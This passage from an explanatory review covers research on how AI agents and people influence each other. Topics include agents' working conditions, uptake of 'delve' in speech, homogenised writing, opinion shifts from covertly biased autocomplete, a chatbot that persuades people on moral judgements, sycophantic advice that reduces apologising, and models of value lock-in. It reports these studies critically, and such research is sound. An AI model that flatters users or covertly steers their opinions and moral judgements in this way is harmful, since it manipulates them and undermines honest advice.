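- **Work:** the manager either accepted the summary quickly or rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining why.
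- **Pay:** it was equal, or unequal because of performance, a coin flip or favouritism towards a human-operated system.
- **Manner:** the manager was either respectful or curt.
- **Stakes:** some agents learned that poor performers might be shut down and replaced.

Afterwards the agents answered a political survey on a scale from 1 to 7. Those that had done the repetitive work expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system. Pay and how the manager treated them made no large difference. The shift was only 2% to 5% of the scale, or at most about 0.3 points. It was larger compared with the usual variation between sessions, reaching 0.6 standard deviations for Claude, whose answers varied little. Claude also became more favourable to redistribution and trade unions, but the other two models did not.

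In a follow-up of 320 sessions, agents wrote a short note for a future instance of themselves. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. In one, Gemini advised its reader to "remember the feeling of having no voice". New agents then read the notes and did the easy version of the job. Those who read notes from overworked agents expressed less faith in the system on average.

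The researchers call the follow-up preliminary. They had asked for the most important things the agent had "noticed, learned, or realized", which invites more reflection than asking for a file of practical tips would. Some agents also showed signs of knowing they were in a study. The experiment measured what agents said, and the researchers have not yet tested whether overworked agents do worse work or sabotage it.

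### Memory decides what lasts

An agent carries what it picks up in one conversation into later ones only through stored notes or retraining. In the overwork experiment, a new agent read notes describing the earlier job and adjusted to them as it would to any other text. A change of this kind lasts only because the notes renew it each time, so deleting them should end it.

Memory makes lasting change possible but doesn't guarantee it. Few personas in the values simulation drifted, even though they read summaries of all their earlier conversations. Their instructions restated their assigned values every time, which may have prevented drift. The overwork experiment tested only one handover. If half of the shift carried over with each new note, an eighth would remain after three handovers, unless more bad work renewed it.

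On Moltbook, what an agent remembers depends on its owner's settings. OpenClaw can keep a running history and summarise the older parts, and some owners let agents edit their own personality files. Wilson and colleagues blocked such editing because an agent's personality had drifted in an earlier case. The forum also serves as memory, because an agent that has forgotten everything can read yesterday's posts and conform to them again. A norm can therefore persist in a community even if none of its members has internalised it.

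Retraining would remove the need for notes. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) studies the effects of retraining by training language models on posts from Moltbook's first twelve days and comparing them with models trained on the same amount of human writing. The comparison is needed because any extra training can change a model, whatever the text is about.

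## What people take over from AI systems

People remember what they pick up in a conversation, while an AI agent loses it if its notes disappear. The clearest evidence that AI has changed someone is therefore what they do without its help. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people sorted images of tissue samples with advice from a fictitious AI that was consistently wrong about some of them. When they later did the task alone, they kept making the same kind of error. In the faces experiment, Glickman and Sharot also found a learned bias in the answers people gave before seeing the network's answers.

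Those tasks had right answers, but AI might also influence people's words, style, opinions, moral judgements and conduct. These range from small habits to behaviour that affects others, and evidence of influence on one is not evidence of influence on the next, since someone can start saying "delve" without changing any of their opinions. The main experiments also differ in what they measured and how long afterwards they measured it.

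| What might change | What the experiments measured | Was AI still helping? | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | spoken descriptions of new pictures | no | minutes later |
| Style | texts written or edited with AI | yes | during the task |
| Opinions | answers to a survey | no | soon after writing |
| Moral judgement | ratings of other people's wrongdoing | no | two weeks later |
| Conduct | willingness to apologise or make amends | no | right after the advice |

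### Words

ChatGPT uses some words much more often than people do. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, measured this by having OpenAI's models edit texts that people had written. A word's score is

log(odds in the edited texts) − log(odds in the originals),

where the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) and *p* is the share of texts that contain the word. If a word appears in 1% of the originals and 20% of the edited versions, its odds rise about 25-fold and its score is 3.2. "Delve" had the highest score of all, above 4.

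When a word like this appears in someone's writing, a chatbot may have written it, so the researchers studied speech instead. The 2026 version of their study covers 737,083 hours of podcasts that had at least two speakers and that a classifier judged to be unscripted.

Words go in and out of fashion anyway, so a rise after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would not prove much by itself. The researchers estimated how often people would have used each word without ChatGPT, using a method called synthetic control. It builds a stand-in for the word from other words, the donors, whose use had followed a similar course over the previous six years:

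expected use in month *t* = *w*₁*y*₁ₜ + *w*₂*y*₂ₜ + …

Here *y*₁ₜ is the share of episodes that contain the first donor in month *t*, and so on. The weights *w* can't be negative and must sum to 1. A program chooses the weights that best reproduce the word's use before the release, then keeps them fixed. Suppose one donor has a weight of 0.6 and another 0.4, and they later appear in 1% and 1.5% of episodes. The expected share is 1.2%, so an actual share of 1.5% is 25% higher than expected. The method works only if ChatGPT has not affected the donors too, so the researchers left out each word's closest synonyms and words that ChatGPT particularly favoured or avoided.

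In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44% more common than expected between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers ran the same test on each of the 100 comparison words, and none departed as sharply from its expected frequency. "Delve" rose 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business podcasts, but fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, though only 13 of these increases were clearly larger than chance would explain.

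In mid-2024, people began using "delve" less. Its use fell to 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a general sample. By then, newer models used it less, and people had started to recognise it as a sign of AI writing. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than expected.

Fashion also makes the original rise harder to interpret, because some speakers may have learned the words from other people rather than from a chatbot, and researchers can't separate the two using podcast data. The rise was probably not the continuation of an older trend, since the researchers found no similar acceleration when they pretended that ChatGPT had appeared in each of 28 earlier months.

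Yakura and colleagues tested direct influence in an experiment with 496 people. In a guessing game, a chatbot described pictures using one word from each of several pairs, such as "mug" instead of "cup", and participants then described the pictures aloud. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures for a future human player. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. The researchers randomly chose which word each person's chatbot used, so earlier preferences can't explain the difference. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

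The effect was about as large as researchers have found in conversations between people. Chatbots may therefore be no better than people at passing on words, but far more people talk to the same few chatbots than to any one person. The experiment lasted only one session, and people have little reason to resist switching between "mug" and "cup".

### Style

Writing can become more uniform even if nobody's vocabulary changes noticeably. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) scored the complexity of more than 880,000 texts for *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* has since published. They then calculated the variance of the scores, which is low when texts are similarly complex.

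The variance fell after ChatGPT's release in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. It had already been falling in the abstracts, but then fell faster. For Reddit and the abstracts, but not the news articles, the share of AI-written text helped predict the variance months later, beyond what the variance's own history could predict. This is still only a correlation. The collections also include texts that AI wrote outright, so a fall in variance doesn't show that people's own writing changed.

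The researchers tested AI editing more directly by having three models edit 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT. The models mostly preserved the meaning, but they typically reduced the variance in complexity by 21% to 50%, which is a fall of 11% to 29% in the standard deviation. However, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose by 23%. The models were GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and an early Gemini, so the size of the effect may be different now. Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the words that were characteristic of earlier GPT models.

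Editing also changed what a text seemed to reveal about its writer. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess writers' traits from their original texts, then ran them on the edited versions. For political party, a combined accuracy score fell from 0.66 to 0.59, where random guessing would score 0.49. The errors were systematic, and the edited texts made writers seem older, more often male, more often Democratic and less empathetic than they were. Readers may therefore get a different idea of who holds which views, even though the writers' politics have not changed.

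*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote about their favourite food, a festival or holiday and a public figure, and wrote an email asking for leave. About half of them received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The most common suggestions for food and festivals included pizza, sushi and Christmas.

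The suggestions made Indian and American texts more similar, raising the average cosine similarity between their vectors from 0.48 to 0.54. The researchers also compared each group's AI-assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones. The suggestions had brought Indian texts closer to American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts closer to Indian writing by 0.12. In one example, a text about Diwali written without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while one written with AI emphasised family gatherings, gifts and happiness.

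Indian writers used a wider range of words with AI than without it, which brought them level with the Americans. Each text could therefore become more varied even as the two groups' writing became more alike. On average, about half of each AI-assisted Indian text came from the suggestions. The experiment did not test how people wrote once the suggestions stopped, so it gives clearer evidence of AI's effect on the texts than of any effect on the writers.

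The loss of variety also depends on when people take part. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, divided story writing into planning, writing, reviewing and revising, and assigned each stage to a person or an AI agent. Stories made entirely by AI scored higher for creativity than those made entirely by people, but they were more alike. When a person did only the planning and AI did the rest, the stories became more varied without becoming less creative. A person who did only the revising also added variety but made the stories less creative.

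### Opinions

An early experiment on opinions, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest had an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set up to favour one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good for society.

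In a survey afterwards, 45% of that group said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Each assistant shifted opinion towards its side by about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to put the average person in the assisted group further towards that side than 58% of those who wrote alone. Few people noticed the bias. Even when the assistant opposed their view, only 30% said its suggestions were not balanced.

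In a later study in *Science Advances*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked for people's opinions beforehand, which the earlier researchers had not done. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools while GPT-3.5 suggested phrases in favour of it. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those of people who wrote alone.

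Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing and shifted less, so the arguments can't be the whole explanation. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it. One side's arguments may also come to mind more easily. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions, though these people may differ from the comparison group in other ways.

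In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its side, while those who wrote alone did not move. Researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others straight afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

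The warnings may have failed because people who know that an assistant was biased still can't tell how far their own opinions have moved. A word is easier to avoid, since a speaker only has to notice it, and people began using "delve" less after they learned to associate it with AI.

The experiments measured opinions only soon after the writing task, so they do not show whether the shift lasts or grows with repeated use. They also can't show which way ordinary assistants push people, because the researchers chose the direction. The effect on a whole population depends on that direction. If 20% of people wrote about an issue with assistants that all moved them 0.4 points the same way, average opinion would move by 0.08 points. If half of those assistants instead moved people equally far the other way, the average would not change. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, points out that as few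 as 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an election, but assistants would have to share a bias to swing one.

AI can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which personalised conversations with GPT-4 lastingly reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Allan and colleagues found that advice could reverse a stereotype as well as strengthen it. Researchers can check whether people's beliefs about conspiracy theories have moved towards the truth, but they have no agreed answer to measure against for the death penalty.

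### Moral judgement

Teng and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change how wrong people think an act is. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral). They discussed four scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings and four with one that kept to non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for a more lenient view if someone's first rating was above 5 and a stricter one if it was below 5.

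| Conversation | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Non-moral topics | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved in the chatbot's direction and had not moved back after two weeks. But the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. Someone who would usually rate an act 7 but happens to choose 8 one day will probably give a lower rating next time, even if nobody argues with them.

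The non-moral conversations don't rule out this explanation, because that group's ratings started near the middle on average, so rises and falls could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out. Choosing at random which way the chatbot argues would be a stronger test. A comparison with human conversation partners would show whether AI is unusually persuasive.

The participants also rated how severely the wrongdoer should be punished. The chatbot had a modest overall effect on these ratings right after the conversation, but the effect had disappeared two weeks later. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to target judgements of immorality, not punishment, which may explain the difference. Even so, two closely related judgements about the same act did not change together, so a change in moral judgement is weak evidence of a change in how people would treat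 an offender.

Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people were unaware of the persuasion, but the evidence is indirect, because someone can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like the chatbot. The paper's title refers to "moral values", but the experiment measured judgements of particular acts. To show a change in a value, researchers would need to find the same shift across new scenarios.

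### Conduct

The best evidence about conduct comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter people or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. The models approved of what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. The paper also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members vote on whether the writer behaved badly. The members had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

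In an example from The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top-rated human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, a norm about shared spaces. GPT-4o excused the person from following that norm, calling their intention to clean up "commendable" and blaming the park for not providing bins.

Three experiments with 2,405 people tested how such advice affects those who receive it. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict, such as those from the Reddit forum, and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the human verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots. Those who talked to the flattering one felt more in the right afterwards, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by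 about half a point, or 10%. The difference in willingness was larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts, at 28% and 21%.

Neither a warm tone nor a label changed these effects. The same reply influenced people about equally whether they were told it came from an AI or from a person. Like the failed warnings about biased writing assistants, this suggests that disclosing the use of AI does little to protect people.

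The experiments compared flattering AI with AI that disagreed more readily, and had no group without advice. They therefore can't show how much of the gap in people's willingness to apologise came from flattery reducing it and how much from the other advice increasing it. An exploratory analysis in the 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. A chatbot that brings up the other side might help people make peace.

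But participants rated the flattering chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that the people who rate answers during post-training also prefer flattering ones, and that training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model. They also simulated 300 conversations in which a chatbot and a paranoid user made each other more paranoid. But GPT-4o mini played both parts, so the simulation is better evidence about chatbots than about people.

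Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do, but did not check whether they later apologised. Evidence about behaviour over a longer period is harder to interpret. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week trial with 981 chatbot users, in which those who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and socialised less. Participants chose how much time to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it.

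People can become less willing to apologise without the norm of apologising changing, because the norm depends on what people expect of one another. Someone whose chatbot has excused them may still face a friend who thinks they owe an apology. If the friend has also consulted a flattering chatbot, both may be surer that they are in the right. They would still agree that whoever is at fault should apologise, but each would expect the other to do it.

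## Lock-in: when people and AI systems hold each other in place

Lock-in occurs when a belief or value has become dominant and contrary evidence or changed conditions no longer dislodge it. Chatbots can change what their users think, and developers train later chatbots on what users write and which answers they prefer. If people and chatbots mostly repeat each other's views, a belief could outlast the reasons for it.

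### Lock-in, consensus and tradition

Suppose everyone believes that about 13% of American nurses are men, and they are right. That belief is a consensus. If the share and the belief both stay at 13% for twenty years, the belief is also stable. It still isn't locked in, because the share hasn't changed and so the belief has had no reason to change.

Now suppose the share of men rises to 40%. The belief is locked in if, instead of noticing and changing their minds, people keep saying 13% because they get that figure from chatbots, and chatbots keep producing it because people keep writing it.

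Traditions also last because people copy one another, but people can drop a tradition when it no longer suits them, as most hospitals did with the nurse's white cap. So a belief's age and popularity are poor evidence of lock-in. Better evidence would be that the belief stayed the same after the facts or conditions changed.

Some writers define lock-in more broadly. *what is lock in*, a post from the group Formation Research, applies the term to any feature of the world that stays stable for a long time, such as the Great Wall of China. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that defining lock-in as a state nobody can leave would exclude a society whose rulers could change it but never will. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature becomes locked in when its long-run outcome goes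 from quite uncertain to much less so. He accepts that this definition has no sharp boundary. It is useful for thinking about the distant future, but the narrower definition used here is easier to test, since researchers can present new evidence and see whether a belief changes.

### How the idea developed

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, warned of "value-lock", in which technology built on language models keeps older, less inclusive views in circulation. Social movements change how people talk about a subject, but a model learns only from the text in its training data. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, for example, Wikipedia's editors covered more shootings of Black people, wrote about new ones sooner and returned to earlier cases. A model trained before then would have learned the older, less complete account. Bender and her colleagues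 doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. They also pointed out that movements the media ignore leave little text behind, a problem that retraining can't solve.

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, connect this worry to older technologies. They cite Langdon Winner's account of how Robert Moses's low bridges in New York limited public transport from poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods to wealthier public spaces. Baron Haussmann's wide boulevards in Paris made it easier to move troops and harder to protest. Gabriel and Ghazavi see algorithmic bias as the same problem in software. A language model is easier to replace than a bridge, but it can express values on almost any subject, while a bridge only affects who can get past it.

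MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* popularized "value lock-in". In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he compares society to molten glass, which can take many shapes until it cools. In another, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he writes that consensus could lead to lock-in because values shared by the whole world would face much less pressure to change.

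MacAskill is especially concerned with people who fix values on purpose. In the Forethought essay's scenario, a dominant government has a highly capable AI enforce a constitution. The government stores copies of the AI in several places and reloads the original to check that later versions still follow the constitution. Lock-in could also happen unintentionally, through ordinary use of chatbots and assistants.

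### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group could lock in a false belief by mistake. In its mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 users all try to estimate the same number, such as the share of nurses who are men. In every round, each makes a new, imprecise measurement. The users tell the AI what they believe and how sure they are, and the AI combines their beliefs and reports the result back.

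Users mistakenly treat each report as fresh evidence, although it mostly repeats evidence they have already counted. In the same way, someone might tell a friend a rumour, hear it back later and take that as confirmation.

The researchers record who trusts whom in a trust matrix, **W**. With two users it looks like this:

| | Trust in the AI | Trust in user 1 | Trust in user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
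| AI | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| User 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |
| User 2 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |

A trust of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and a trust of 0.1 means counting only a tenth of it. The zeros between users mean that they never talk to each other. Confidence, measured as one divided by the variance of a belief, then follows the rule

confidence in the next round = own evidence so far + **W** × everyone's stated confidence.

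Suppose there are 100 users, trust is 0.1 in both directions, and each user has one unit of evidence. The AI counts a tenth of each user's confidence, which adds up to 10 units. Each user then counts a tenth of the AI's confidence and gains one unit. After another round trip, they gain one more unit from the same evidence, although nobody has learned anything new. In general, each round trip multiplies the old evidence by

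(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If each round trip multiplies the strength of the evidence by 0.9, each echo is weaker than the last. The original evidence and its echoes add up to at most ten times the original, and new measurements eventually correct any early error. If the factor is 1.1, the echoes grow. After 50 round trips, the latest echo of the first measurements is 117 times as strong as the originals, while new measurements still enter at their normal weight. The group becomes more and more certain of a number that depends mainly on its earliest evidence. The threshold is a factor of 1, which 100 users reach with a trust of exactly 0.1 each way. At the threshold, the group still finds the truth but becomes overconfident.

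Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold, the probability of settling on the true value is zero. (Their formula refers to each member's private average, but that always approaches the truth, so the result must be about the beliefs members form after listening to others.) The final estimate can still be very close to the truth. With 100 users, equal trust in both directions and a factor of 1.1, the equations imply a final error of only about 2% of the typical error in a single measurement, because the errors in many people's early measurements average out. Greater trust increases the final error because fewer measurements then decide the result. Near the threshold, the model therefore explains excessive confidence better than it explains badly wrong beliefs.

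### How realistic is the threshold?

Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak because a group of 100 users needs so little trust to meet it. But this depends on the AI adding up its users' confidence. If it averaged their confidence instead, its trust in each user would be 1/(*N* − 1), and the factor would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then occur only if users trusted the AI more than they trusted themselves, however many users there were. The researchers make a similar point about people, who may be influenced less by a poll of five million than by a conversation with five friends.

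The users also never learn how the AI gets its answers. To avoid the mistake, they would have to count only what was new since the AI's last report. Few people could do that with a real chatbot, but people might get a similar result by giving little weight to an answer they had heard before.

Users in the model keep gathering independent evidence through their measurements, but their trust in the AI doesn't change when those measurements disagree with it. A real user who repeatedly caught a chatbot in the same error would probably trust it less, and that could undo the lock-in. If the factor fell from 1.1 to 0.9 after 50 round trips, the echo would shrink back to its original strength in about 45 more. An extension of the proof allows trust to vary, but only slowly and without falling below the threshold. The researchers name fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data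 as forces against lock-in, but leave open how strong they are.

In this model, letting users talk to one another makes them more vulnerable to lock-in, because they also count one another's evidence repeatedly. If each user trusted five other users at 0.1 each, 50 users would be enough to reach the threshold instead of 100. If each trusted ten others at that level, they would reach it without any AI. Yet people have always heard their own opinions back from friends, and their beliefs do change, so they probably discount repetition more than the model allows or meet evidence too strong to ignore.

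### A simulated group and a year of real chats

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. They gave 100 agents, all running on GPT-4.1 Nano, opinions from a debating forum on Reddit. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model acted as an authority and combined all the agents' opinions into one. The agents, which treated it as an expert, then revised their own views.

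The researchers scored opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, with opposite positions at the two ends. On every topic, the group ended near 0.1 or 0.9. One topic was whether people would remember the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not retiring when she was ill. The agents were split at first, with an average near 0.5, but after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9.

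This is evidence of consensus rather than lock-in, because the agents never received new evidence that might have changed their positions. They might also have reached consensus without the authority. All the agents ran on the same model, and De Marzo and colleagues found that copies of a model can move to one side of a question just by seeing one another's positions.

To look for the loop in real life, the researchers turned to WildChat, with 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models over about a year. They extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure covers users' messages and only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. For every pair of concepts, it finds the smallest branch that contains both:

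diversity = 1 − log(average of *T*/*B*) / log *T*,

where *T* is the number of concepts in the whole tree and *B* the number on that branch. If the tree has a million concepts and every pair shares a branch of 1,000, the diversity is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. It would be 1 if the concepts were unrelated and 0 if they were identical.

The researchers expected diversity to fall over time. It fell in conversations with GPT-4, but with GPT-3.5 Turbo it rose on three of their six measures, including the main one. They suggest that users may have been learning to use the chatbot for more purposes. Diversity also tended to increase with use among light users and decrease among heavy ones, though this comparison is unreliable because people who find a chatbot unhelpful tend to stop using it.

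They also expected diversity to fall faster whenever a new version replaced an old one, since the new version would have learned from more recent human data. During the period, the site switched to a newer GPT-3.5 twice and a newer GPT-4 twice. Updates were therefore more frequent than Bender and colleagues had expected, although an update may not involve complete retraining. At all three switches with enough data, the trend in the main measure turned downwards. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend suggests that the switch contributed to it. Among the most active 1% of users, updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant.

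Qiu and colleagues call this evidence early and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. A new version could change what people talk about because it answers differently or does certain tasks better, even if it learned nothing from users. The measure also tracks subjects rather than opinions. If a thousand people all asked about abortion, it would record very little diversity, even if no two of them agreed.

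### An assistant with an old picture of its user

A belief about nurses can be wrong because the facts have changed. Values can also fall out of step with circumstances. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this for personal assistants that learn what their users care about. In its simplest form, the model has two equations:

d*V*/d*t* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

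d*M*/d*t* = λ(*V* − *M*)

*V* stands for the user's values, *M* for the assistant's picture of them, and *E* for the values that would serve the user best in current conditions. The user learns from experience at rate *w*, and the assistant updates its picture at rate λ. Here λ is a learning speed, not a degree of trust.

The researchers use "alignment strength" (α) to mean how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards the values it has on record, which are always somewhat out of date. They acknowledge that this use of the term may not be standard. An assistant that noticed its user had changed and helped with the new goals would be well aligned in the ordinary sense but have a low α.

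Suppose that conditions change at a steady speed *v*. Eventually the user and the assistant both change at the same speed but stay behind. The second equation then gives a gap of *v*/λ between the user's values and the assistant's picture. Putting this into the first equation gives the user's distance from *E*:

lag = ((α + λ)/(λ*w*))*v*.

The table uses the researchers' default settings, λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05. The last column shows what the same equations imply after a single sudden change.

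| Pull towards past values (α) | User's lag | Lag of the assistant's picture | Steps for the user to get halfway to the new values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20*v* | 30*v* | 14 |
| 0.1 | 40*v* | 50*v* | 25 |
| 0.5 | 120*v* | 130*v* | 80 |

Even without an assistant's influence, people take time to adjust. A strong pull makes the delay six times as long.

Whether this counts as lock-in is debatable. The researchers simulated a sudden, extreme change and describe the group with an α of 0.5 as trapped, but they also prove that disturbances always fade in the basic model. With the default settings, the user would still have 37% of the distance to go after 120 steps, roughly when that simulation ended, but would eventually get most of the way there. If conditions keep changing, the user keeps moving but never catches up. By the definition used here, the assistant delays change but doesn't prevent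 it.

### The trust trap

In the table, the assistant's picture is always 10*v* behind the user, no matter how far the user has fallen behind. This matters because users in the model judge an assistant only by how well it matches their own values. They use it with probability exp(−γ × gap²), where γ is 5 by default.

If conditions moved steadily in one direction by 0.002 per step, the gap would be 0.02 and people would use the assistant 99.8% of the time. With an α of 0.5, their values would be 0.24 behind. Their overall benefit would be 0.87, compared with 0.99 with no pull, on a scale where 1 means a perfect fit with current conditions. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. The assistant seems reliable because it agrees with the user, but it agrees partly because both are out of date.

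Flattery makes the trap harder to notice. With a gap of 0.5, people would normally use the assistant 29% of the time, but they would use it 88% of the time if flattery hid 90% of the gap's effect.

One simplification exaggerates the trap. The assistant's pull stays the same however rarely people use it, so even someone who has almost stopped using it would feel its full influence. The strength of the pull is also a guess. Experiments show that AI can shift opinions, but they mostly tested shifts towards positions the researchers had chosen, rather than back towards a user's own past values.

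### Subcultures and institutions

Tomašev and colleagues also let people influence one another. Suppose that two communities live in different conditions, so that the best values are +1 for one and −1 for the other. If social influence has strength *c*, the first community settles at

*w*/(*w* + 2*c*),

and the second at the same distance below zero. With no social influence, each has the values that suit it. If *c* equals *w*, they settle at +⅓ and −⅓, and if *c* is much larger, both end up near zero, which suits neither.

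The assistants don't cause this loss. Conditions are constant in this version, so each assistant's picture of its user becomes accurate and it stops pulling the user. The assistants have an effect only under a further assumption, such as a developer building the same fixed values into all of them. The outcome also depends on how people choose their contacts. Separate communities survived in a simulation where people regularly reconnected with those whose values were most similar to their own.

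Slow change in people can also slow their institutions. In another version, social conditions respond partly to what people currently value, as laws and customs do. If conditions would change at speed *v* by themselves, their actual speed becomes

*v* / (1 + (κ/*w*)(1 + α/λ)),

where κ is how quickly institutions adjust to people's values. With κ equal to *w*, change happens at half speed when α is 0, a third when α is 0.1 and a seventh when α is 0.5. The researchers call this double stagnation, because people hold institutions back and the slower institutions give people less reason to change.

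### Why no pull at all comes out best

Tomašev and colleagues prove that under steady change, any increase in α makes users worse off, so the best value is as close to zero as possible. This is because the assistant learns only from the user, who already lags behind the change, so it can only pull the user backwards.

Real assistants also learn from news, research and other people. Suppose a share *k* of the assistant's pull were towards current conditions and the rest towards the user's past values. With the default settings, the assistant would do no harm at *k* = ⅓, however strong its pull. With *k* = ½ and α = 0.5, the user's lag would be about 12*v*, less than the 20*v* of someone with no assistant. The proof is therefore a reason to worry about assistants that learn only from their user's history, not about influence in general.

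An assistant can also hide current conditions from its user. In one version in the paper, people learn about the world partly through the assistant, which filters information through its old picture of them. If half of what they learn comes this way, the lag at an α of 0.1 rises from 40*v* to 90*v*. A real assistant could bring its user some new information and leave out the parts that don't fit its old picture of them.

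The model also assumes that conditions determine which values are best, so falling behind a change in conditions is always a loss. The researchers say this assumption fails when the change itself is harmful, such as an erosion of human rights, and that a pull towards past values might then protect people.

### Adaptive alignment

The remedy that Tomašev and colleagues propose is adaptive alignment, in which the assistant loosens its hold when its user needs to change. Its pull follows

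dα/d*t* = −ηα(*V* − *E*)² + κ(α₀ − α),

where α₀ is the normal strength of the pull, η is how quickly the pull weakens, and κ is now how quickly it returns to normal. When the user is far from *E*, the first term is large and the pull weakens. Once the user has caught up, the pull recovers.

Weakening the pull isn't enough. In a simulation, the assistant's estimate of the user's values stayed close to the old ones while the user moved on, so the assistant drew the user partly back when the pull returned. Making the assistant learn faster during the change largely solved this. Faster learning also helps in the basic model. With an α of 0.5, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag from 120*v* to 40*v*. The researchers warn that an assistant that updates very quickly may swing back and forth.

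The harder problem is that the remedy requires knowing how far the user is from the best values, which nobody can measure directly. The researchers say a real system would need indirect signals. An assistant that could estimate this distance well would have some of the knowledge that it lacks in the basic model, which would weaken the case for a pull of zero. A practical version might occasionally ask users whether they still hold a recorded preference.

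### Too much trust or too old a picture

Lock-in has a different cause in each model. The loop that Qiu and colleagues describe requires people and AI to trust each other too much, and it can occur even if the AI knows exactly what its users currently believe. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, an assistant with an outdated picture of its user is enough, and nobody has to mistake their own views, repeated back to them, for new evidence.

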